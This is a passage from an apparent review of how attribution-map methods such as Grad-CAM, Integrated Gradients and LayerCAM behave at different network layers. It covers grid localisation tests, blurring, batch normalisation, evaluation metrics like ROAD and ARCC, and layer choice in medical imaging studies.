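Even with these properties, the map depends on choices. A pixel that equals the baseline always gets zero, so with a black baseline the method gives no credit to a black tyre, even if the network recognises the car by it. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight path from the baseline is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. But as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, each such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first, whereas averaging over every order of switching the inputs on gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

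### Four photographs in a grid

Pixel-level maps usually look noisier than Grad-CAM maps and locate objects less well. But people normally compute Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, so the comparison changes the layer as well as the method, as in the localisation results of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues. Rao and colleagues argue that Grad-CAM has the easier task. In VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG16, it explains only the last three of eleven weight layers, and it starts from activations that already respond to whole parts of objects.

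They therefore ran every method at the same three layers of VGG11 and an 18-layer ResNet: the image, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. They joined four ImageNet photographs of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid, 448 pixels wide. They used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, so that each contained strong evidence for its own class and probably little for the others. For a grid of this size, the middle layer has 56 cells a side, and the last convolutional layer has 28 in VGG11 and 14 in the ResNet. They used bilinear upsampling to enlarge the maps from both layers to the size of the grid.

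The localisation score for a class is the share of the map's positive attribution that falls on the right photograph:

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} \sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the photograph of the class being explained and $A^+(p)$ is the attribution at pixel *p*, with negative values set to zero. A map with positive totals of 6, 2, 1 and 1 on the four photographs scores 0.6 for the first. A uniform map scores 0.25.

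Applied to the input image, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were almost as likely to assign positive values to the wrong photographs as to the right one. Grad-CAM did no better at this layer. On VGG11, its median score was below that of a uniform map because it marked edges in all four photographs. At the last convolutional layer, Integrated Gradients and gradient times activation located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. Occlusion, which slides a blank patch over the target layer and records the change in the network's score, also improved to a similar level.

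The three methods agree at the ResNet's last layer because only global average pooling and one linear layer follow it. Grad-CAM and gradient times activation therefore give the same map up to a constant, and so does Integrated Gradients if it starts from zero activations. The localisation score ignores negative values, so the three methods must score the same apart from small effects of interpolation.

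VGG11 is more informative because its head has three fully connected layers, though the grid probably makes the methods' results more similar there too. The head was built for a single photograph, so Rao and colleagues slid it over 64 overlapping windows of the grid and averaged the scores. A cell near the middle falls in up to 49 of these windows, at a different position in each. Its gradient is therefore averaged over many positions, leaving less variation for Grad-CAM's averaging to remove. The two methods could differ more on an ordinary photograph.

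The choice of method still mattered at the last layer. LayerCAM was the only activation-based method that did not improve in later layers, probably because it drops negative gradients and so highlights places where the combined evidence counts against the class. Plain gradients were no better than chance on the ResNet, where average pooling gives every location the same gradient. RISE, which randomly masks the target layer and rates each location by the scores of the masks that leave it visible, did poorly at all three layers.

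A map can get a low score and still describe the network correctly. In one grid with two breeds of dog, the network's output for one breed also depended on features of the other dog, so a faithful map had to mark both dogs. Rao and colleagues suspect that many apparent failures are of this kind.

### Photographs that cannot affect the score

To rule this out, Rao and colleagues passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave it its own head. The other three photographs could not affect that head's score, so any attribution to them must be wrong. They put two different photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners to test whether a method marks the class wherever it appears or only in the photograph the head used.

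The table shows how the test works for the top left head, with one channel and one cell for each photograph. The channel responds to the class, so it is strong in both corners.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient of the top left score | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| LayerCAM | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

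Grad-CAM applies the mean gradient of 0.5 to all four photographs and assigns the disconnected copy as much attribution as the one the head used. Its localisation score is 2 / 5 = 0.4. LayerCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and scores 1.

The experiment had the same outcome. Last-layer maps from Grad-CAM and the other methods that give each channel a single weight concentrated on both corners, and these methods scored lower than on the ordinary grids. LayerCAM, Integrated Gradients and gradient times activation were nearly perfect at every layer, and their small errors came from upsampling. This result adds LayerCAM, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not include in their similar test on VGG16. It also extends the criticism of averaging to the ResNet, but only to one with separate heads.

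Rao and colleagues also tried a less artificial version, with separate heads but shared convolutional layers. The receptive fields then let each head use information from slightly past the edge of its photograph, but the results hardly changed.

The test is easy to pass because it doesn't check anything inside the right photograph. A method that marked random pixels there and nothing elsewhere would score 1. Integrated Gradients applied at the image scores nearly perfectly when the photographs are disconnected and close to chance when they are connected, so it reliably leaves out pixels that have no effect but is poor at showing which pixels matter most.

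### What happens when a fine map is blurred

Rao and colleagues suspected that noise was hiding useful information in the pixel-level maps, so they blurred them with a Gaussian kernel whose standard deviation was a quarter of its width. On VGG11, Integrated Gradients applied at the image and blurred with a 257-pixel kernel scored higher on the ordinary grids than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though it explained the whole network. When the photographs were disconnected, the blur carried some attribution across the borders, which lowered the score only slightly.

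Blurring helps because it lets positive and negative values cancel. Suppose the right photograph has four pixels with attributions of 5, −3, 4 and −2, and a wrong one has 4, −5, 3 and −4. The score counts only the positive values, which sum to 9 and 7, so the right photograph gets 9 / 16 = 56% of the total. If a blur replaces each value with its photograph's average, the pixels become 1 on the right photograph and −0.5 on the wrong one, and the score rises to 100%. The original map also favoured the right photograph, but only when positive and negative values were added together, giving 4 for the right photograph and −2 for the wrong one.

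They also compared the blurred maps with Grad-CAM image by image, using the rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores. A high correlation means that both methods do well or badly on the same images.

| Width of the kernel, pixels | No blur | 9 | 17 | 33 | 65 | 129 | 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
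| Integrated Gradients, ResNet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input, VGG11 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input, ResNet | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Blurring with the 129-pixel kernel gives the highest correlation with Grad-CAM, 0.80, but it was the 257-pixel kernel that beat Grad-CAM on VGG11. The blur that agrees best with Grad-CAM is therefore not necessarily the best at localization.

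Rao and colleagues explain the agreement by the limited area that each deep cell effectively depends on. For gradient times input, one can write out the reasoning. Let $A_j$ be an activation in the last convolutional layer and $g_j$ the gradient of the class score there. If the network uses only ReLUs and has no biases, the map at pixel *i* and the sum over pixels are

$$M_i = \sum_j g_j \, x_i \frac{\partial A_j}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial A_j}{\partial x_i} = A_j$$

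The first equation is the chain rule. The second means that the pixels' contributions to each activation add up to that activation. The pixel-level map is therefore the last layer's map, $g_j A_j$, with each value split into positive and negative pieces that are scattered over the cell's receptive field. Adding up the pieces recovers the value. A wide enough blur approximately does this addition, so the blurred pixel-level map must resemble the last layer's map to some extent.

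This can't be the full explanation. The equations describe gradient times input, but its correlation with Grad-CAM never exceeded 0.49. Integrated Gradients, for which the equations hold only roughly, reached 0.80. VGG11 has biases and Grad-CAM averages its gradients, and both could have weakened the match.

### What the blurring result implies

One can read the result as support for either layer. If a blurred map of the whole network closely resembles a map of the head, the last layer seems to be a fair summary of where the evidence lies, and Grad-CAM needs only one backward pass instead of dozens. But the blurred map hardly marks disconnected photographs, whereas Grad-CAM does. Someone who needs to know that a region had no effect therefore has a reason to prefer the input, at least away from the region's borders.

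Neither interpretation supports using a pixel-level map for its fine detail. The 129-pixel blur kernel has a standard deviation of 32 pixels, twice the distance between neighbouring cells in VGG11's last convolutional layer, so the blurred map is coarser than the Grad-CAM map it resembles. In the unblurred map, a strongly positive pixel may be next to an equally strong negative one, and only their sum is of much use for judging the region.

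Like the Pointing Game, the grid test can't show whether finer detail would be useful, because a method only has to pick the right quarter of the grid. The correlations compare one score per image, not the maps themselves, so two methods could put their attribution on different parts of the same dog and still correlate perfectly. Rao and colleagues do show examples in which the blurred maps and Grad-CAM mark similar regions, including cases where both mark the wrong photograph.

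### Batch normalisation

On the ResNet, blurring improved Integrated Gradients but not gradient times input. Rao and colleagues attribute the failure to batch normalisation, which the ResNet uses after its convolutions and VGG11 does not. During training, batch normalisation subtracts each channel's mean, divides by its spread and then applies a learned scale and constant. After training, the mean and spread are fixed, so the step multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another.

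Subtracting a channel's mean can create evidence that gradient times input doesn't count. Suppose the pixels in a region give a convolution an output of −1 in a channel whose mean is −4. With a spread of 1 and no further scaling, subtracting the mean gives 3, which passes through the ReLU. If the class score rises with this activation, the region looks like evidence for the class. But the pixels' contributions, multiplied by a gradient of 1, still add up to −1, because the other 4 came from subtracting the mean. Blurring the map only sums nearby pixel values, so the result is smoother but still has the wrong sign.

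FullGrad's formula describes the same problem for a whole network. The pixel attributions sum to the class score minus the biases' contribution, which can be large with batch normalisation. Integrated Gradients attributions always sum to the full change in the score from the baseline, however large the biases are, which may be why blurring still helped the method on the ResNet.

To test the idea, Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment on a VGG11 with batch normalisation. Wider kernels again brought no systematic improvement. This is good evidence that batch normalisation is responsible, since the two versions of VGG11 are otherwise alike, but it doesn't confirm the proposed mechanism. So in practice, one can't judge gradient times input without saying which network it is for.

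### More networks, and an exception

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the tests to seven networks and to layers at every depth. Integrated Gradients and gradient times activation improved steadily towards the last layer. Grad-CAM performed poorly until close to that layer, then improved sharply. Blurring raised the correlation between Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG19, but only from 0.16 to 0.48 on a 152-layer ResNet, so the close match on VGG11 doesn't hold for every network. Five of the seven networks end in global average pooling and one linear layer, which again forces the main methods to agree at the last layer.

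The correlation was highest with the 129-pixel kernel in every network reported. If the blur works by adding up each cell's receptive field, the best kernel should be wider for networks with larger fields. The last convolutional layer has a field 134 pixels wide in VGG11 and 252 in VGG19. But the effective fields may differ by less, and each kernel was about twice as wide as the one before, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

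The 2023 version also included layer-wise relevance propagation, which did well at every layer, even at the image. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that only the layer matters. In the convolutional layers, the best configuration used the same rule as FG-CAM, which divides each cell's value among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. A related rule gives positive contributions extra weight, controlled by a setting γ. Localisation was good at the commonly used γ of 0.25 but poor at 0.01 or below, especially at the image.

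Rao and colleagues think the method succeeds because this rule keeps the sign that each value had at the last layer. If so, even this exception localises well at the image largely because of the last layer, and its map leaves out evidence against the class from the layers in between.

The method also fails in a way that Integrated Gradients cannot. Rao and colleagues took a network with disconnected photographs and inserted a layer that doesn't change the output. One new unit sums the activations from the disconnected photographs, another computes the negative of that sum, and the two cancel in the next layer. Suppose the connected photograph contributes 5 and the new units contribute 45 and −45. The output is still 5, but the rule ignores the −45 and divides the 5 in proportion to 5 and 45. The connected photograph gets 0.5, and the disconnected ones get 4.5. The layer is contrived, but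 the example shows that a method that localises well on one network may not be faithful on another that computes the same function.

### Later comparisons at equal layers

Later studies compare methods at the same layer. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) applied twelve methods at the input image and at the last layer of five networks, including a vision transformer. They added noise to each image 100 times and checked which pixels reliably stayed in or out of the brightest part of the map. At the input image, almost no pixels were stable under Integrated Gradients or gradient times input on an 18-layer ResNet, while layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE did much better. All methods were more stable at the last layer, partly because its grid is coarse, and a map with few values stretched over the whole image can contain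 less noise.

Stability alone was also a poor guide. At the ResNet's last layer, plain gradients were among the most stable methods, but they gave nearly the same grid pattern for every image and located the right photograph no better than chance. Deleting the pixels they marked still made the network's confidence fall steeply. Anani and colleagues attribute this to the pattern of the deletions disrupting the network.

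RISE was among the best methods at locating the right photograph in the study by Anani and colleagues, but among the worst in the study by Rao and colleagues. The scoring probably explains much of the difference. Anani and colleagues counted only the pixels that stayed in the brightest part of the map. Rao and colleagues counted all positive attribution, and RISE gives some to nearly every pixel.

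Resolution can distort a comparison even when the layer is the same. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports a version of the Pointing Game that first averages every map over cells of 16 by 16 pixels. This brought the leading methods' scores closer together, so some of their apparent differences came from the scale of the maps. On a vision transformer, however, a new variant of layer-wise relevance propagation still located objects better than every other method tested.

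The network's training also affects localisation scores. *How to Probe* (2025) uses the grid test to compare differently trained networks instead of attribution methods. Because a score depends on the network, the target layer and the method, a difference between two scores is evidence of a difference between the methods only if the network and layer are the same.

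## How a layer is chosen in practice, and which tests can guide the choice

Most people who compute attribution maps have one network and one method, usually Grad-CAM, and need to pick a layer. In medical research, they often choose by looking at maps from several layers and keeping the ones that make sense to them.

### Layer choices in medical studies

In a 2021 conference abstract, *Multi-layer backpropagation of classification information with Grad-CAM*, Hong and Zhang compared layers on brain scans. They adapted VGG16 and VGG19 to recognise two forms of multiple sclerosis in MRI slices from 19 patients and 19 healthy people. All the maps they show come from three neighbouring slices of one patient. They judged the last convolutional layer the best compromise and its maps the easiest to interpret. A map from the block before it highlighted so little that they found it hard to interpret.

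Both networks had global average pooling before the output layer. In VGG19, Hong and Zhang also computed a map at the last pooling layer. If only the global averaging and the output layer follow that layer, the map's cells add up to the class score, as in CAM, before Grad-CAM removes the negative values. Hong and Zhang preferred the map at the convolution before that pooling layer, although Grad-CAM doesn't have this property there.

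Julian, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-omic analysis of deep learning-derived phenotypes*, chose a layer nearer the middle. They trained two autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers, here 256, and then rebuild the image from the list. One was trained on photographs of the back of the eye and the other on cross-sectional scans of the retina, all from the UK Biobank health study. The researchers looked for numbers associated with heart disease or dementia, and used Grad-CAM to find which part of the eye each number depended on.

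The part of the autoencoder that compresses the image had five convolutional layers for the photographs and four for the scans. Maps from the earliest layers had no recognisable meaning and those from the deepest were too coarse, so Julian and colleagues used the third layer for both kinds of image. Where Grad-CAM gave no interpretable map, they switched to LayerCAM or to a neighbouring layer and marked these exceptions in the figure legends.

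Lee, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Image-Based Auxiliary Assessment of Radiation Pneumonitis*, compared all seven convolutional layers of their network. They used 2,399 CT slices from 46 patients treated for lung cancer to study radiation pneumonitis, a lung inflammation caused by radiotherapy. Their network was the discriminator of a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial images and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Each layer halves the side length of the grid, from 256 cells after the first layer to 4 after the last.

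Lee and colleagues looked for maps that lay mainly in the chest and lungs, had little activity in irrelevant background and matched visible signs of pneumonitis. They set no numerical threshold. The fifth and sixth layers, with 16 and 8 cells a side, looked best. They then passed the activations of these two layers to separate classifiers, which made the diagnosis, so choosing the layers by eye affected the diagnosis as well as the maps.

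Some researchers combine layers instead. Scholler and colleagues added the Grad-CAM maps from the ends of VGG16's fourth and fifth blocks because, on their large images, the fourth block's map has 180 cells a side and the fifth's only 90. (Dividing a 1.3-millimetre image into 90 cells makes each about 14 micrometres wide, so the 45 micrometres they report is probably a mistake.) In *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures for Breast Lesion Classification*, Frees, Bolling and Bhagirath (2025) averaged maps from the second-to-last and third-to-last groups of layers in a 50-layer ResNet.

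Frees and colleagues, Hong and Zhang, and Lee and colleagues all cite the finding of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues that late layers work best. Hong and Zhang use it to support choosing the last convolutional layer, and Lee and colleagues use it to support choosing the fifth and sixth of seven layers. The finding is too general to settle which late layer to use, so researchers have to decide by visual inspection.

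### What choosing by appearance can hide

People check attribution maps partly to find out whether a network relies on the wrong thing. If they choose the layer because its map looks right, they can no longer use the map to find this out. Suppose a network recognises patients by the bed they lie on. A test like that of Lee and colleagues would reject a layer whose map highlights the bed and accept one whose map happens to highlight only the lungs, so readers would see only the second map.

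Having more layers to choose from makes this more likely. If each map had a one in five chance of falling in the lungs by accident, and the layers were independent, the chance that at least one of seven maps would do so would be 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar maps, so the real chance would be lower.

Lee and colleagues had blacked out everything outside the chest before training, so the classifier could not have used the bed as a cue, but it could still have used a shortcut inside the chest. The 35 patients with pneumonitis supplied only 542 slices with signs of it, about 15 each. If most of these slices came from the same level of the chest, a classifier could do well by recognising that level, and the maps would still highlight areas inside the chest.

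A more basic problem is that the maps may not explain the diagnosis, even though they looked right for pneumonitis. The only output that Lee and colleagues describe for the discriminator is a score for whether a slice is real or artificial. Unless they used an output that the paper does not describe, the maps show what made a slice look real. The diagnosis comes from separate classifiers, which include decision trees and a method that looks up similar cases, and Grad-CAM cannot pass gradients back through these.

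Hong and Zhang's maps carry a similar risk. Hong and Zhang report adding altered copies to their set of slices and then splitting it into training, validation and test sets, but they do not mention keeping all of a person's slices in the same set. If they did not keep them together, VGG19 could have reached its 95% accuracy partly by recognising individual brains. Their maps highlighted the frontal and temporal regions, which would seem reasonable whether the network had learned to recognise the disease or individual patients.

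### A defence of choosing by eye

A researcher can choose a layer for its readability without choosing what the maps will show. They might look at a few examples, decide that the third layer is neither too fine nor too coarse, and then use it for every image, including those whose maps turn out to be unfavorable.

Julian and colleagues offer some support for this. They reported that some of their numbers depended on artefacts, such as those a cataract causes, or on the background colour of the eye, which they say may reflect ancestry, social circumstances or age. Choosing the layer by visual inspection therefore had not removed all the inconvenient findings.

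Their second check needs no target layer. They took an image for which one of the 256 numbers was close to average, moved that number four standard deviations up and down, and rebuilt the image each time. If the blood vessels changed, the number was probably related to them. This check can disagree with Grad-CAM even when both are correct, because it shows how the number affects the rebuilt image, while Grad-CAM concerns how the autoencoder computed the number.

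The defence is weaker for the maps that Julian and colleagues replaced, because they changed the method or layer when a map was not interpretable instead of keeping a setting fixed in advance. An uninterpretable map may have been correct, since a predicted number can depend on faint changes all over the image. They acknowledge that many of the rebuilt images changed in this diffuse way, but they show only those that people could interpret. The same two ophthalmologists, both co-authors, reviewed the maps and the rebuilt images, so their reading of one may have influenced their reading of the other.

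The timing of the choice therefore matters. A layer chosen on a few images and then kept for all the others can still produce an unwelcome map. Dalena and colleagues kept the last convolutional layer even though many of the bright spots in their maps fell in the air around the patient. If they had switched to a layer whose maps stayed inside the head, they might never have suspected a shortcut.

Lee and colleagues could also have replaced visual inspection with a test for part of their task. They wanted layers with useful activations, so they could have trained a classifier on each layer's activations and compared the classifiers' accuracy on patients left out of the training. They reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.921 for the two layers they chose, but on only ten test patients and without results for other layers. They plan to do a layer-by-layer analysis.

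### Average Drop and ADCC

Domeniconi and colleagues also distrust human judgement of maps, because people tend to prefer the map they expect. They examined several measures that require neither a human judge nor a known answer, and found that meaningless maps can score well on some of them.

Average Drop multiplies the image by the map, so bright regions stay visible and dark regions turn black. If the network's confidence in the class is $p$ for the full image and $p_M$ for the masked one, the drop is

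$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{\max(0,\; p - p_M)}{p}$$

and lower is better. (Domeniconi and colleagues print $p_M$ in the denominator, which is probably a slip, because the drop could then exceed 100%.) A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score of 0. More generally, the measure hardly ever punishes a map for marking too much.

ADCC, an older measure, tries to fix this by adding two more quantities. Complexity is the average value of the map, so it is high when much of the image is bright. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map computed from the masked image. ADCC is the harmonic mean of the three parts, which is low if any one of them is low:

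$$\mathrm{ADCC} = 3 \left( \frac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{1 - \mathrm{AD}} \right)^{-1}$$

The map of ones now fails because its Complexity is 1. But Domeniconi and colleagues found another meaningless map, HalfCAM, that passes. It is 0.5 at every pixel except two, one of which is 0 and the other 1. It halves the image's brightness, but a network can usually still recognise the image, and the map's Complexity is only 0.5.

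### ROAD and ARCC

ROAD tests the order in which a map ranks the pixels. Like the insertion and deletion scores, it changes the image step by step, but it fills the removed pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings. It does this once starting with the highest-ranked pixels and once starting with the lowest-ranked. The score is the average difference in confidence after removing 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels:

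$$\mathrm{ROAD} = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{k} \left( p_k^{\text{lowest first}} - p_k^{\text{highest first}} \right)$$

If the map is good, removing the lowest-ranked pixels does little harm and removing the highest-ranked does a lot, so the difference is large. HalfCAM ranks almost all pixels equally, so removing pixels in either order does about the same harm and the score is close to 0.

Domeniconi and colleagues propose ARCC, which is ADCC with ROAD in place of 1 − AD. Some invented numbers show the effect:

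| | Reasonable map | HalfCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Coherency | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 − Complexity | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 − AD | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| ROAD | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| ADCC | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| ARCC | 0.74 | 0.06 |

The experiment used 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks. HalfCAM's scores on Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real attribution methods, but it scored low on ROAD and ARCC, as did a map of random values and a map of ones with a single zero.

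ROAD depends only on how a map's pixels rank by value. Domeniconi and colleagues took a Grad-CAM++ map and raised every value to the power 1/8, which turns 0.1 into 0.75 and makes most of the map bright. ROAD stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. ARCC can therefore help distinguish a map that marks one region from a map that marks nearly everything. But because of this sensitivity, a user can often raise ARCC by increasing a map's contrast, without learning anything more about the network.

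### Shapes on uninformative backgrounds

To find out which measure to trust, Domeniconi and colleagues made images for which they knew the right map. They drew circles, squares and triangles, either filled or hollow, on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The colour, size, angle and position of the shapes varied at random, and some shapes were very small. All six classes shared the same backgrounds, so the background could not reveal the class, and the test images had backgrounds that were not in the training set. The networks classified about 99% of the test images correctly, so their predictions must have depended on the shapes.

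Maps from ten attribution methods were each compared with the true shape. A good measure should give the highest scores to the maps that match best. ARCC scores correlated most strongly with how well the maps matched, and Average Drop scores most weakly. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds where the known answer comes from removing body parts, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well, and Average Drop was again the weakest.

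ARCC's lead on the shapes may be partly due to their small size. The right map for a small shape is mostly dark, and Complexity gives higher scores to dark maps regardless of what they mark. The known answer may also differ from what the network uses. A network can recognise a square from one corner, and it has to use the area inside the outline to tell a hollow circle from a filled one. If the true map for a hollow circle contains only the outline, a faithful map could score lower for marking the inside.

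Domeniconi and colleagues applied all the CAM methods at the end of the shallowest stage, which is the benchmark's main limitation for choosing a layer. The results show that ARCC can help compare methods at one layer, but not that it can compare layers, whose maps differ in coarseness and often in how much of the image they cover.

### RefineCAM's scores

Domeniconi and colleagues then used ARCC to evaluate their method RefineCAM, which multiplies the map from a shallow layer by the maps from deeper layers. The table shows average ARCC on 1,000 ImageNet images before and after refinement. ShapleyCAM derives its channel weights from game theory, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a pixel-level gradient map. ConvNeXt-Tiny is a recent convolutional network, and Swin-Tiny is a transformer.

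| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Swin-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.15 → 0.07 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.30 → 0.27 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.34 → 0.35 | 0.41 → 0.50 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.42 → 0.48 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.39 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.19 |

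Refinement raised 13 of the 20 scores. It lowered Guided Grad-CAM on every network and four of the five methods on the transformer.

Every case starts from the map of the shallowest layer, which few people would use on its own. Domeniconi and colleagues don't include the usual last-layer map in this table. The rise from 0.37 to 0.51 for Grad-CAM++ on ResNet18 therefore shows that deeper maps improve a poor shallow one, but not whether someone who already uses the last layer should switch.

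Changing the method improved the shallow map as much as combining layers did. On ResNet18, LayerCAM without refinement scored 0.52 at the shallowest layer, slightly more than Grad-CAM++ with refinement. Refinement may also improve scores partly because multiplying maps increases their contrast. One could check this by raising the shallow map to a power until it is as dark as the refined map, then comparing their scores.

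### Localisation and faithfulness can favour different layers

Localisation scores compare a map with the object, while faithfulness scores compare the map with the network's behaviour. The two scores agree only if the network uses the whole object and nothing else. Suppose a bird covers six pixels of a small image, and the network recognises it by two pixels of its head and one pixel of the branch it sits on. A late layer's map equally marks the whole bird and two background pixels beside it. An early layer's map marks only the three pixels the network uses.

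| | Late layer | Early layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels marked | 8 | 3 |
| Overlap with the bird | 6 / 8 = 75% | 2 / 7 = 29% |
| Used pixels lost when the three brightest are removed | 0.75 on average | 3 |

Late layers tend to score better on localisation tests, and early layers on faithfulness tests. The opposite can also happen. On the ResNet, Han and colleagues' finest-grained SRD maps located objects best but were less faithful than the coarser ones.

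The way a test replaces pixels can also favour one layer. When the map is fine, the test may remove pixels scattered over the image, and ROAD can largely restore these because it fills each gap from its surroundings. A coarse map leads the test to remove whole blocks, whose contents are lost. ROAD could therefore favour a late layer even if both maps marked equally important pixels. Replacing pixels with black may instead favour an early layer, because scattered black dots can disrupt a network's predictions wherever they fall. Averaging the fine map over the coarse map's cells would make the comparison fairer, but it would also discard the detail that makes an early layer attractive.

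Planting a cue avoids much of this difficulty. In Birchfield's experiment, the white square was the evidence the network had learned to use, so a map that located the square was also faithful. Someone choosing a layer could add such a marker to one class of training images, retrain the network and see which layers produce maps that highlight it. The result would hold for the retrained network and for small, sharp cues such as a 5-pixel square, but a different layer may be best for a faint haze across both lungs.

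### Randomising the weights

*Sanity checks for saliency maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced another test, which checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The test replaces the weights of one layer after another with random numbers, from the output back towards the image, and recomputes the map each time. If the map still looks like the original once all the layers have random weights, its appearance comes from the image or from the network's structure. According to Rebuffi and colleagues, guided backpropagation in particular fails this test.

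Rebuffi and colleagues ran the test on VGG16 with a photograph of an Irish terrier. The maps from gradient times activation and Selective NormGrad looked random once the randomisation passed the last convolution of the fourth block. Gradient times activation kept its pattern longer when they added their extra training step. They attribute this to greater class sensitivity, since the step moves the network towards the class being explained. In another method, the same persistence would count as a weakness, so the result needs interpretation. They show only one image and don't include Grad-CAM.

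For choosing a layer, it helps to randomise only the head and leave the layers up to the target intact. The activations then stay the same, and any change in the map comes from the gradients. Suppose a target layer has two channels and three cells, and the first cell lies on a dog:

| | Dog | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, first channel | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Activation, second channel | 3 | 0 | 1 |
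| Map with trained weights, 2 and −1 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Map with random weights, 0.5 and 0.8 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Both maps are brightest on the dog because both channels respond strongly to it. A researcher choosing by eye would accept either map, although the second comes from an untrained head with random weights. If this happens for many images and many sets of random weights, a bright spot on the dog at that layer is poor evidence that the head used the dog.

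The randomisation test is more useful for ruling layers out than for ranking them. A map of pure noise would pass if the noise changed with the weights, and a map from an early layer may change more just because there are more layers after it to randomise. The test also cannot distinguish a sound reason from a shortcut, since a network learns both through its weights.
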